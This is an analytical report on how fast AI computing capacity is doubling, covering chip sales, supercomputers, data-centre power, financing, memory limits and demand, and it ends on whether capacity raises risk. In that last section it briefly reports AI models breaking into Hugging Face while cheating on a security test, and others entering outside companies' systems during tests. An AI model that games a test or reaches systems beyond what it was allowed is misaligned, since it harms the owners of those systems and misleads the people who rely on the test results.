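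Only Nvidia has data for the whole period, so it is the only constant set. Its capacity grew 3.3-fold, the same as the published estimate. Google's data begin in late 2022, which raises the second figure a little. The third figure is the highest because it treats each maker that enters the data late as new production. The true rate for the whole industry probably lies between 3.3 and 3.9, so the missing makers can shorten the doubling time by at most about a month.

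Oddly, the table does not give the published 3.3 when all makers are included. The published estimate may have included the unfinished last quarter of 2025 as it stands. Adding that quarter, as in the fourth row, pulls the end of the line down and gives a slope and interval close to the published ones. The interval widens because the unfinished quarter is so far below the others.

Epoch AI does not mention leaving out the unfinished quarter when it describes the regression, so it may have included that quarter by accident. This is only a guess, because Epoch AI also revised the table on 28 January, after publishing the estimate. The late arrivals made growth look too fast, and if the guess is right, the unfinished quarter partly offset that error by making growth look slower.

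The surge is a more serious problem because no single growth rate describes the period. In the refit with all makers and complete quarters, sales are 14 to 31 percent below the line for the three quarters through the first quarter of 2023, then above it for the next eight. In the last two quarters, they are 15 and then 23 percent below it. Independent errors would rarely form such long runs. The pattern shows that the data follow a curve, so the stated intervals are too narrow and extending the line will overestimate future sales.

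The data since 2024 fit a straight line much better. Quarterly sales typically deviate from it by about 7 percent, against 21 percent for the longer period. The result also barely depends on which companies are counted, since Nvidia alone again gives 2.7-fold growth. The fit rests on only seven quarters, but 2024 is still the better place to start. Epoch AI also starts its trend there in related work on who owns the world's AI chips, because coverage of earlier periods is thin and makes the totals unstable.

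### How the stock can grow faster than sales

The January headline happened to be about right for the stock in the most recent year, although it misdescribed the regression. The table's cumulative sales since 2022 rose from 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of September 2024 to 16.54 million a year later, a 3.3-fold increase with a doubling time of 6.9 months. Quarterly sales grew 2.9-fold over the same year, and have grown an average of 2.6-fold a year since the start of 2024.

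These numbers are compatible because a stock's growth depends on how large the additions are compared with what already exists. Let *S* be the stock at the start of a year and *A* the computing power added during it. The stock then grows by a factor of

(*S* + *A*) / *S* = 1 + *A* / *S*

In the year to September 2025, additions (*A*) were 11.56 million, 2.3 times the opening stock (*S*) of 4.98 million, so the stock grew 3.3-fold.

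If sales had always grown 2.6-fold a year, additions would have been only 1.6 times the opening stock, and the stock would also have grown 2.6-fold. But the opening stock was unusually small because so few chips had been sold before the surge. Of the 4.98 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of September 2024, 3.94 million, or 79 percent, had been sold in the previous twelve months. With steady 2.6-fold growth, that share would have been 62 percent.

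This effect wears off. Every year of large sales builds up the stock against which the next year's sales are compared. At the end of 2025 the stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents, including about 13 million added that year. Suppose that additions grow exactly 2.5-fold a year from then on:

- In 2026, additions are 32.5 million and the stock reaches 52.5 million, which is 2.6 times as much as a year earlier. Its doubling time is 8.6 months.
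- In 2027, additions are 81 million and the stock reaches 134 million, a factor of 2.55 and a doubling time of 8.9 months.

Each year the gap between the stock's growth factor and 2.5 shrinks to about two-fifths of its previous size, so the two doubling times soon become nearly the same. If sales accelerate, the stock grows more slowly than sales for a while, then its growth rate catches up in the same way.

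The table's flaws hardly affect this comparison. If the Trainium2 estimates are scaled down in proportion, the stock still grows about 3.3-fold and quarterly sales since early 2024 still grow 2.6-fold. The table also omits the other makers' chips from before 2024. If these amounted to a tenth of the recorded stock at the end of 2023, including them would add about 0.16 million H100-equivalents to both totals and lower the stock's growth factor from 3.3 to just over 3.2.

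### Which figure fits late 2026?

For late 2026, nine months is the better estimate of the doubling time for both quarterly additions and the total stock of computing capacity. Epoch AI was still using that figure for quarterly additions on 18 November. If additions have kept to their trend, the stock should be doubling slightly faster. Epoch AI also reported that day that 8-bit computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year, which matches the calculation above.

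An insurer estimating how much new hardware will need cover next year needs the figure for additions. A firm estimating how much AI the world can run at once needs the total stock, less the chips still waiting for installation. The seven-month doubling time remains a fair average for sales from 2022 to 2025, but it is a poor basis for planning. Starting from 13 million in 2025, additions would reach 142 million in 2027 if they grew 3.3-fold a year (doubling every seven months), but 81 million if they grew 2.5-fold (doubling every nine). A planner using the seven-month figure would therefore expect 74 percent more new computing power in 2027 than one using the nine-month figure.

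The nine-month estimate could also soon be out of date. Epoch AI reports some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. Random variation around an unchanged growth rate could plausibly explain it.

With so little data, a test of this kind can miss a large change, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that growth has been steady. Suppose sales scatter around their trend by 7 percent, as they do in the January table, and an analyst compares the growth rate in five quarters with the rate in the next five. Growth would have to fall from about 2.9-fold to 2.2-fold a year, lengthening the doubling time from under eight months to more than ten, before the difference became significant at the usual 5 percent level.

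A slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations. In the last quarter of 2024, when Blackwell chips first arrived in volume, the computing power that Nvidia sold rose 49 percent from the previous quarter. It rose 37 percent in the next quarter, then 12 percent and 25 percent in the two after that. A trend of 2.5-fold a year corresponds to 26 percent a quarter, so growth was well above the trend while customers were switching to Blackwell and at or below it afterwards.

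The upgrade from the B200 to the B300 made growth in the later quarters look slower. The two chips count as the same number of H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic, but the table's typical price is $37,000 for a B200 and $43,000 for a B300. The same spending on B300s therefore bought about 14 percent fewer H100-equivalents, though the B300 was better in ways that the unit doesn't measure. Some of the measured slowdown may come from the way Epoch AI counts capacity.

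Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but had recorded no sales of it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. So the October estimate comes at a point in the product cycle when growth would be expected to dip.

Growth appears to be picking up at Broadcom, which supplies Google. Its revenue from AI chips and related equipment reached $16.7 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, 3.2 times as much as a year earlier, and it expected $21.7 billion in the next quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026).

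The doubling of Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents, is enough to affect the world total. If additions had followed the 2.5-fold trend since the third quarter of 2025, they would have been about 7.7 million in the second quarter of 2026 and 9.7 million in the third. Broadcom's extra million would supply half of that increase. The other makers' combined shipments would then need to grow by only 15 percent in the quarter to keep the total on trend.

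Nvidia's sales still matter most because it supplies most of the computing power sold. If its sales growth jumps once the figures include Rubin, as it did with Blackwell, the weak quarters of 2026 were probably a lull. If Rubin sells in volume and capacity additions still grow by less than 26 percent a quarter, the doubling time has lengthened beyond nine months.

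## Do other measurements show the same growth?

Other measurements of AI computing mostly show it doubling every seven to ten months. They track the largest supercomputers, the largest data centre or one company's chips rather than the world's total capacity, which can grow at a different rate. Most of them come from Epoch AI, which also produced the chip-sales estimates, so one mistaken assumption could affect several of them.

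### The largest supercomputers

The supercomputer study by Pilz and colleagues, published in April 2025, covers about 500 systems dating from 2019 to early 2025. The researchers found them by searching company announcements, the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, and Epoch AI's database of AI models. To qualify, a system had to be on one campus, use chips suited to training large models, and reach at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system of its day.

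After setting aside uncertain entries, the researchers estimated the growth rate from a much smaller group, the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. The fitted trend shows performance in 16-bit arithmetic growing 2.5-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7, which means it doubled about every nine months. The number of chips in a leading system and the performance of each chip contributed equally, each growing 1.6-fold a year, which multiplies to about 2.5.

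Comparing the record holders directly gives slower growth. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. In March 2025 it was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had a little over 50 times Summit's performance, which is a doubling every 13 months over about six years.

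The two results differ because one starts from a high point: Summit, which was far ahead of most other top-ten systems in 2019. Pilz and colleagues found several other systems from 2017 and 2018 that were also well above the later trend. They left those years out of the regression because they had too little data, and they note that including them would probably have lowered the growth rate for the number of chips. The nine-month figure therefore describes the typical system that has entered the top ten since 2019, and the record rose more slowly over the same period.

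The performance of leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year, doubling every 8.4 months, while that of leading public systems, such as those of national laboratories, grew 1.9-fold a year. The companies' rate is the better guide to recent years because their share of the computing power in the dataset rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025.

Supercomputers and chip sales both have a doubling time of nine months, but the match is partly a coincidence, so one figure doesn't fully confirm the other. The world's total computing power depends on more than the size of the leading systems, because companies can also build more of them. If systems grew 2.5-fold a year in size and 1.5-fold in number, their combined computing power would grow 3.75-fold.

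### The largest single data centre

Epoch AI also tracks the record for the computing capacity of a single data centre. For most sites, it estimates peak power from satellite images, permits and company statements, then multiplies that by the number of operations per second that the owner's usual chips perform per watt. For a few sites, including Colossus, the owner has disclosed the number and type of chips.

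In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from about 80,000 H100-equivalents to about 760,000. Sites belonging to Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta held the record at different times. Epoch AI reports ten past observations, but its table lists nine. Fitting a trend to those nine gives the same growth of 3.3-fold a year.

The trend is based on only nine or ten record holders, and their capacities and opening dates are uncertain. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its capacity estimates for record holders to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth, and the same share of opening dates to be within three months. To test how much these errors could affect the trend, the researchers changed the capacities and dates at random 1,000 times, picked out the record holders again each time and refitted the trend. The middle 90 percent of the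 results ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold growth a year, which means doubling every ten months to every five. That range includes the nine-month doubling time for chip sales, so the data can't establish that the record is growing faster than chip sales.

The record also moves in steps, so its average growth rate depends on when it is measured and can change even if the industry's underlying pace does not. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and that no site would be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. If so, the average doubling time since August 2024 will have lengthened to about ten months by September 2027. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion campus to reach 3.7 million in January 2028, which would bring the average back down to a little over seven months.

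Adding up all the sites in Epoch AI's table overstates the world's growth. The sites total about 0.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2025 and 4.9 million a year later, though Epoch AI did not calculate these totals. That is more than a fivefold increase, while the world's stock of chips roughly tripled. The database concentrates on facilities that opened in 2024 or later, with some exceptions, and leaves out many older and smaller ones. A sample of new, large sites will nearly always grow faster than the whole.

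### Why computing power grows faster than electricity use

The record for electrical capacity has grown more slowly than the record for computing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold growth a year. This figure, published in September 2026, covers the power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads.

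The difference comes from the chips' energy efficiency. A site's computing capacity is its power multiplied by the operations per second that its chips perform per watt, and each new generation of chips performs more of them per watt. If the computing record grows 3.3-fold a year and the power record 2.3-fold, computing capacity per watt is growing about 1.4-fold a year. The comparison is rough, because the site with the most computing capacity isn't always the one with the most power.

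Pilz and colleagues found a similar result in their supercomputer study. The leading systems' power needs doubled about every year, and their performance per watt rose 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because of better chips. Multiplying these figures gives performance growth of 2.7-fold a year, slightly above the 2.5-fold that the researchers measured directly. Part of the difference is rounding, because they also give the doubling time for power as 13 months, which lowers the product to 2.5.

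Anyone planning power supplies or insuring buildings would therefore overestimate physical growth if they relied on the doubling time for computing. At the supercomputer study's rates, computing capacity would multiply by about 16 in three years and power by about 8. Hardware costs also rose more slowly than computing, at 1.9-fold a year.

### Nvidia's installed base

The ten-month doubling time for Nvidia's chips since 2019 comes from an estimate Epoch AI published in February 2025, eleven months before its chip-sales dataset. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it ends before Blackwell chips made up much of the stock.

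The estimate is still useful because it shows the effect of broken chips, which the chip-sales dataset doesn't subtract. Epoch AI calculated that hardware failures had removed about 7 percent of Nvidia's total computing power, or 27 percent on pessimistic assumptions. Even the pessimistic figure changes the growth estimate little. If the share lost had risen from zero to 27 percent over six years, an analyst who ignored the failures would overstate annual growth by about 5 percent and report a doubling time of 10 months instead of 10.7.

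### Capacity to run AI agents

Inference capacity appears to be growing faster than computing power. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. These rates correspond to doubling times of 5.4 and 8.7 months.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined Epoch AI's chip-sales data with its index of inference performance. The 4.6× growth in inference capacity and the 2.6× growth in 8-bit operations rely on the same chip counts, so any error in the number of chips sold would affect both. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 shows that the average chip became about 1.8 times as good at running agents per 8-bit operation, a ratio that depends mostly on the index.

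The index takes into account memory speed, which matters especially for agents. An agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, and at each step the chips must fetch the model's internal numbers and a growing record of what the agent has done.

A single year's growth may not last. Some of it probably came from a one-off switch to Nvidia's 72-chip racks, whose fast internal connections suit the index's workload. The result also depends on that choice of workload. A firm that uses AI to classify short documents would gain less from faster connections than one that runs long agent tasks.

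Even so, inference capacity is more relevant to a firm's risks than total computing power, because it limits how much work AI models can do for customers and staff. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens, the words and fragments of words that models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

### How independent is the evidence?

The supercomputer study had four authors, three of whom were affiliated with Epoch AI, which maintains the resulting database. Epoch AI also produced the data-centre records, the estimate of Nvidia's installed base and the inference figures. The agreement among these results is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate organisations had produced them.

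The chip sales figures and data-centre records overlap less in their data than in their authorship. The sales figures come from company revenue and chip prices, while the data-centre records come mainly from power estimates, so if Epoch AI had assumed the wrong price for a Blackwell chip, only the sales figures would be off. Both rely on the same chip specifications, so the problems with rating Blackwell in 8-bit arithmetic affect them equally. The power record avoids these problems because it is measured in watts, and it also shows very fast growth.

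A complete count of the chips in the world's data centres would properly test the sales figures, but Epoch AI's count is still far from complete. At the end of March 2026, its database listed 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation. Epoch compares that with the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025, which allows three months for installation. Because the count is incomplete, it could have revealed a large error in the sales figures only if the database had listed more chips than were reportedly sold.

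Estimates from other organisations are scarce, and Stanford HAI almost certainly restated Epoch AI's. It gives the same growth rate, and its account of Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's shares closely matches the one in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. The two publications should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

Financial data also points to rapid growth, though it doesn't measure computing capacity. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment accounted for almost 40 percent of US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4-fold a year, doubling about every six months, and that OpenAI's is growing 3-fold, doubling about every seven and a half months. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But these are two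 of the fastest-growing buyers, and they can increase their spending faster than the world adds chips by taking a larger share of the chips.

The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental organisation, forecasts much slower growth, but in electricity demand rather than computing capacity. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the agency expects AI data centres to need about twice as much power by the end of the decade. Doubling over roughly four years means growth of 19 percent a year. If performance per watt kept improving 1.34-fold a year, as it did for leading supercomputers, computing capacity would grow about 1.6-fold a year and double every 18 months.

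The forecast is consistent with the measurements, because computing capacity could have doubled every nine months until now and its growth could still slow. But the forecast conflicts with the nine-month trend continuing to 2030. Four more years at that pace would multiply capacity by 39, and with the same gains in efficiency, data centres would need about 12 times as much power.

### Two common confusions

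METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, also published a seven-month doubling time in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), but for the "time horizon" of AI models rather than computing capacity. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

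More computing capacity can help developers train models with longer time horizons, but the two don't grow at the same rate. METR's latest estimate, from November 2026, is that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. The estimated doubling time for chip sales lengthened from seven months to nine during 2026. Someone who used METR's figures to measure computing capacity would therefore conclude that its growth had sped up, which the chip data don't support.

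The other confusion is over the 10 to 20 percent coverage estimate, which Tech Jack Solutions wrongly attached to the chip-sales figure. It belongs to the supercomputer study. Pilz and colleagues calculated it by comparing the systems they had found with estimates of the total number of AI chips companies had made and sold.

A reader who confused the two, and took the estimated 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to be only 10 to 20 percent of the total, would overestimate the total at 100 million to 200 million. Tech Jack Solutions also reasons that if the visible fraction doubles every seven months, the rest is "almost certainly growing at a comparable or faster rate". The chip-sales trend doesn't depend on that assumption, because it already covers most of the chips.

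The separate data-centre database covers a larger share of the world's AI computing power. It began with 13 large US sites, which according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held about 15 percent of that power in late 2025. Coverage reached 26 percent at the end of March 2026 and 44 percent, across 86 sites, in September. Much of the increase came from adding sites to the database, so the growth in its total does not show how fast the world's capacity is growing.

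The table lists the doubling times by what they measure. It includes METR's figures in the last row only because they often come up when people discuss growth in computing.

| Quantity | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2022 to 2025 | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2024 to 2026 | 9 months |
| Performance of supercomputers entering the world's top ten | 2019 to early 2025 | 9 months |
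| Power needs of the same supercomputers | 2019 to early 2025 | 12 to 13 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | August 2024 to May 2026 | 7 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | Mid-2024 to 2026 | 10 months |
| Total computing power of Nvidia's chips | From 2019, estimated in February 2025 | 10 months |
| World capacity to run AI agents | One year, reported in November 2026 | 5.4 months |
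| Electricity demand of AI data centres (forecast) | To 2030 | About 4 years |
| Length of tasks that AI models complete (not computing capacity) | Estimates of March 2025 and November 2026 | 7 months, then 3.6 months |

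## Can growth at this rate continue?

A firm or insurer that plans with a nine-month doubling time assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue. Growth in capacity additions is the product of growth in spending and growth in the processing power that a dollar buys. The supply of electricity and the output of chip factories limit these additions, however much money buyers have.

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. For additions to computing capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending must grow about 1.9-fold (2.5 / 1.3). Spending has recently grown almost that fast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. At that rate, additions would grow 2.4-fold a year (1.84 × 1.3),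 doubling every nine and a half months. This is only a rough check, since the spending also covers buildings and Amazon's retail business. But it suggests that, on a logarithmic scale, about 70 percent of the growth comes from higher spending and 30 percent from more cost-effective chips.

### Money

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) adds Oracle to the four companies and finds that their capital spending rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025, or roughly a third a year. He reports projections of over $800 billion for 2026, which would double the 2025 total and, for the first time, exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow (the cash their businesses generate before investment).

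Capital spending has been catching up with operating cash flow for some time. In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted trends to the same companies' accounts and found capital spending growing about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent. On those trends, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow in early 2027 at Alphabet, Google's parent, and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta. It did so at both companies in the third quarter of 2026, though Alphabet's figure included a European fine and a large bill for TPU inventory.

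Further growth in spending therefore depends increasingly on outside investors. By June the five companies had raised $255 billion by selling shares and borrowing, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). They also use leases and joint ventures, in which others put up most of the money. Meta, for example, owns only a fifth of its large projects in Louisiana and Texas and will pay rent on them.

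Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus drawing 1 gigawatt, about as much electricity as 850,000 American homes use, costs $41 billion. About two-thirds of that is for computing equipment, and the rest is for buildings and power infrastructure. He expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032. Together with work on later projects, this would cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or about 3.6 percent of GDP a year. For comparison, his March draft put railway investment between 1865 and 1890 at 2.4 percent.

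Even a boom of that size would fall far short of the nine-month trend. If the five companies' spending roughly represents the total for the first two years, about $9.1 trillion remains for 2027 to 2032, an average of $1.5 trillion a year. The nine-month trend requires spending to grow 1.9-fold a year. Starting from $800 billion, spending would reach that average in 2027 and about $5.7 trillion in 2029, around 17 percent of current US GDP. Epoch AI argues that annual spending could keep more than doubling from about $1 trillion, a slightly faster pace, only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

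In the short run, lenders seem willing to finance this growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion in debt for its chips and data centres. The largest deal, worth $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 gigawatt of TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom has promised to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, but at 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest protected portion.

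This is good evidence that a fast-growing developer can borrow, but it doesn't show that the whole industry can do so every year. Broadcom profits from the chips whose financing it supports, so a slump in AI would hurt both the borrower and the guarantor. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such loans rely on uncertain demand and on the credit of a few tenants. The chips are also poor collateral because they lose value as better ones are released. If a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year, the computing power of a five-year-old chip costs about 27 percent of the chip's original price.

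Investors could also lose patience. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that the boom can last only if AI firms meet high earnings expectations. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day in October after its earnings disappointed investors, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026).

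Fitzgerald considers it likely that the four largest spenders will make $1 trillion in capital investments in 2027, only about 37 percent more than they plan for 2026. If chips became 30 percent more cost-effective, annual additions to computing capacity would grow 1.8-fold, and their doubling time would lengthen to about 14 months. However, recent spending forecasts have been far too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

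### Power and buildings

Utilities can take years to connect a large site to the grid. In *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, Martucci (2026) also describes local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment, and cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity will come online. Microsoft has already cut its 2026 budget by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity, though its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply.

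SemiAnalysis nevertheless expects construction to accelerate. It had forecast 43 gigawatts of new data centres in 2027, but Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter called that too aggressive and guessed that the world would build about 25. SemiAnalysis responded in October by raising its forecast to 50 gigawatts in *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), roughly as much as the world had built in total by the end of 2024.

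The main evidence for this forecast is 40 campuses, totaling over 24 gigawatts, that are due for delivery in 2027. Most are more than half finished, with their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment already in place. Several hundred other sites are at an advanced stage. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind the forecast, so it has an interest in defending it, but a count of construction sites is still better evidence than Gerstner's self-described "hunch". For his figure to be right, almost all the other sites, or many of the 40, would have to be delayed.

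The disagreement greatly affects the doubling time. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 0.9 million per gigawatt. If performance per watt keeps improving 1.34-fold a year, as it did for leading supercomputers, a gigawatt will support about 1.6 million by the end of 2027. The nine-month trend implies that 81 million H100-equivalents will be added in 2027, which would need about 50 gigawatts. Gerstner's 25 gigawatts would support only 40 million, about a quarter more than the additions the trend implies for 2026.

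So the nine-month trend can continue only if SemiAnalysis is roughly right and someone fills the buildings with AI equipment. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, computing equipment for 50 gigawatts would cost about $1.4 trillion, more than the $1 trillion in total investment that Fitzgerald expects from the four largest spenders. Unless other buyers made up the difference, some of the new space would stand empty or go to ordinary computing.

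Political opposition is a bigger threat after 2027, because builders have already started most of the sites due that year. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 gigawatts of planned US capacity face new risk following November's midterm elections. That is more than Van Nieuwerburgh expects the country to complete by 2032, although developers usually plan many projects that they never build.

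### Chips and memory

Chip supply can rise quickly when a manufacturer has secured its materials and factory space. The computing capacity of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, mostly because of higher volume. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more chips, which means the average chip was about 21 percent more powerful. That improvement came from a switch to more powerful models, which will not happen every quarter.

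Broadcom and its financial partners plan more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone would cost up to $700 billion.

Memory production may be harder to expand. Three companies make more than 90 percent of the world's DRAM, the type of memory that AI chips use. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and typically takes several years to start production. Data centres will use roughly 70 percent of the world's memory output in 2026. Taking all the rest from phones, PCs and other devices would give them a one-time increase of only about 43 percent.

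Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* (2026) forecasts that DRAM capacity will grow 50 percent between 2026 and 2028. If data centres also took as much memory as they could from other users, their supply would roughly double in those two years. Over the same period, the nine-month doubling trend would multiply additions of computing power by more than six. This comparison overstates the problem, because AI chips can also take memory from ordinary servers, and improved manufacturing can fit more data on each silicon wafer. But the gap is large enough to make memory a serious threat to the trend. Ontiveros and colleagues also think memory and processor chips could replace buildings and power as the main constraint in 2027 and 2028.

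The memory industry expects a long shortage. SK Hynix's chief executive told reporters that 2027 would be the worst year and that the shortage would last until about 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, sees little chance that supply and demand will balance before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Both companies sell memory and benefit when customers rush to order it, but customers are acting on the same expectation. Han (2026) reports in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* that manufacturers had finished much of their negotiation over 2027 supply by August.

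A shortage also lets suppliers charge more, so each dollar buys less processing power. If higher prices cancelled out a whole year's improvement in chips, additions to computing capacity would grow only as fast as spending, by 84 percent, and the doubling time would be almost 14 months.

### Demand

This construction could produce more capacity than customers want. In May 2026 Epoch AI argued that a shortage was more likely, because demand for inference was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply it was growing 3.4-fold.

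To estimate supply, the researchers calculated how quickly Nvidia's Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model whose design is public, and adjusted the result to match 111 real test runs. They estimated that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second when requests were short, but only 500 million when each request included 128,000 tokens, which can happen in long agent tasks.

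Demand is harder to measure. Google's token traffic had grown about tenfold in a year, as had an outside estimate of the total for all providers. The researchers also extrapolated from heavy AI use at Meta and Apple to all the world's software engineers who use AI daily, and estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could easily meet that demand if requests were short, but might not if they were long.

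The growth rates matter more than the starting levels. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, a fivefold surplus disappears in 18 months. If supply instead grows 4.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured in November for AI agent capacity, the surplus lasts about two years. But token counts are an imperfect measure of demand for chips, because a token from a small model takes much less computing than one from a large model. Tokens from small models may account for much of the tenfold growth.

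Signs of a shortage had already appeared in the spring. Anthropic had reduced customers' quotas at peak hours, and the price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year. Epoch AI expected access to the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Such a shortage supports further investment, since owners can rent out new chips at good prices, but it does not speed up grid connections or memory factories.

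### Three years ahead

The table starts with an installed capacity of 100 and follows it for three years in four cases.

| Case | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 328 | 1,077 | 3,530 |
| Doubling every 9 months | 252 | 635 | 1,600 |
| Slowing: 9 months, then 12, then 18 | 252 | 504 | 800 |
| Flat spending, chips 30% more cost-effective each year | 180 | 285 | 420 |

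In the first two cases, capacity after *m* months is 100 × 2^(*m*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time in months. With a nine-month doubling time, capacity doubles four times in three years, from 100 to 1,600. In the slowing case, capacity grows 2.5-fold in the first year, 2-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. Capacity would grow at about the third-year rate if chips kept improving at their usual pace and spending grew only 23 percent a year, as fast as the large technology companies' operating cash flow has been growing.

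The last case starts with 52.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, as the nine-month trend implies, including 32.5 million added that year. If spending then stayed flat, better chips would still raise annual additions by 30 percent a year, and the total would more than quadruple in three years.

After one year, the nine-month and slowing cases are identical, so a planner can't tell them apart from the first year's growth. By the third year, the nine-month forecast is twice as high as the slowing one, and the seven-month forecast is more than four times as high. The slowing case is the most sensible basis for a three-year plan. Doubling in nine months is possible for 2027 if data centres open on time, buyers beyond the four largest spend heavily, and memory makers deliver. Three more years at that pace would require spending to rise about sevenfold, which neither the financing nor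 the memory forecasts support.

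## Does more computing capacity mean more risk?

A new chip does not cost a retailer or a bank anything until somebody uses it in a way that goes wrong. Warnings about the pace of AI usually skip this step and treat growth in computing capacity as growth in risk. A simple formula makes the missing step explicit:

risk = *k* × capacity^*e*

Risk here means the losses that firms and individuals can expect in a year. The exponent *e* measures how strongly risk depends on capacity. If *e* is 1, doubling capacity doubles the risk. If it is 0.5, doubling capacity raises the risk by 41 percent, and if it is 0, capacity has no effect. The factor *k* stands for everything else that affects risk, such as laws, the number of criminals and the quality of safeguards.

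If *k* stays constant, the doubling time of risk is the doubling time of capacity divided by *e*. If capacity doubles every nine months, risk doubles every 18 months when *e* is 0.5 and every 45 months when it is 0.2. If capacity grows eightfold over three years, as in the slowing case above, risk would grow eightfold when *e* is 1 and 1.5-fold when it is 0.2.

There are at least five routes from capacity to loss, and *e* need not be the same for each.

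### More capable models

Developers can use extra capacity to train more capable models. These models raise risk if their new abilities do more to help attackers or cause accidents than to help defenders.

The evidence for new abilities is strongest in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. According to Epoch AI, 21 major software organisations published about 2,500 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in July, roughly five times the monthly record before the announcement. Late that month OpenAI reported that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. The models combined at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic then reported that its own models had got into outside companies'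 systems during tests, though by simpler means.

The break-ins are direct evidence that capable models can do damage nobody asked for. The vulnerability count is harder to interpret. Epoch AI thinks part of the increase may come from people searching harder, and owners can repair a vulnerability once it is public. Anthropic and OpenAI are using their models to find such flaws before criminals do. The count measures an ability that attackers and defenders both have, so risk rises only if attackers exploit flaws faster than owners fix them.

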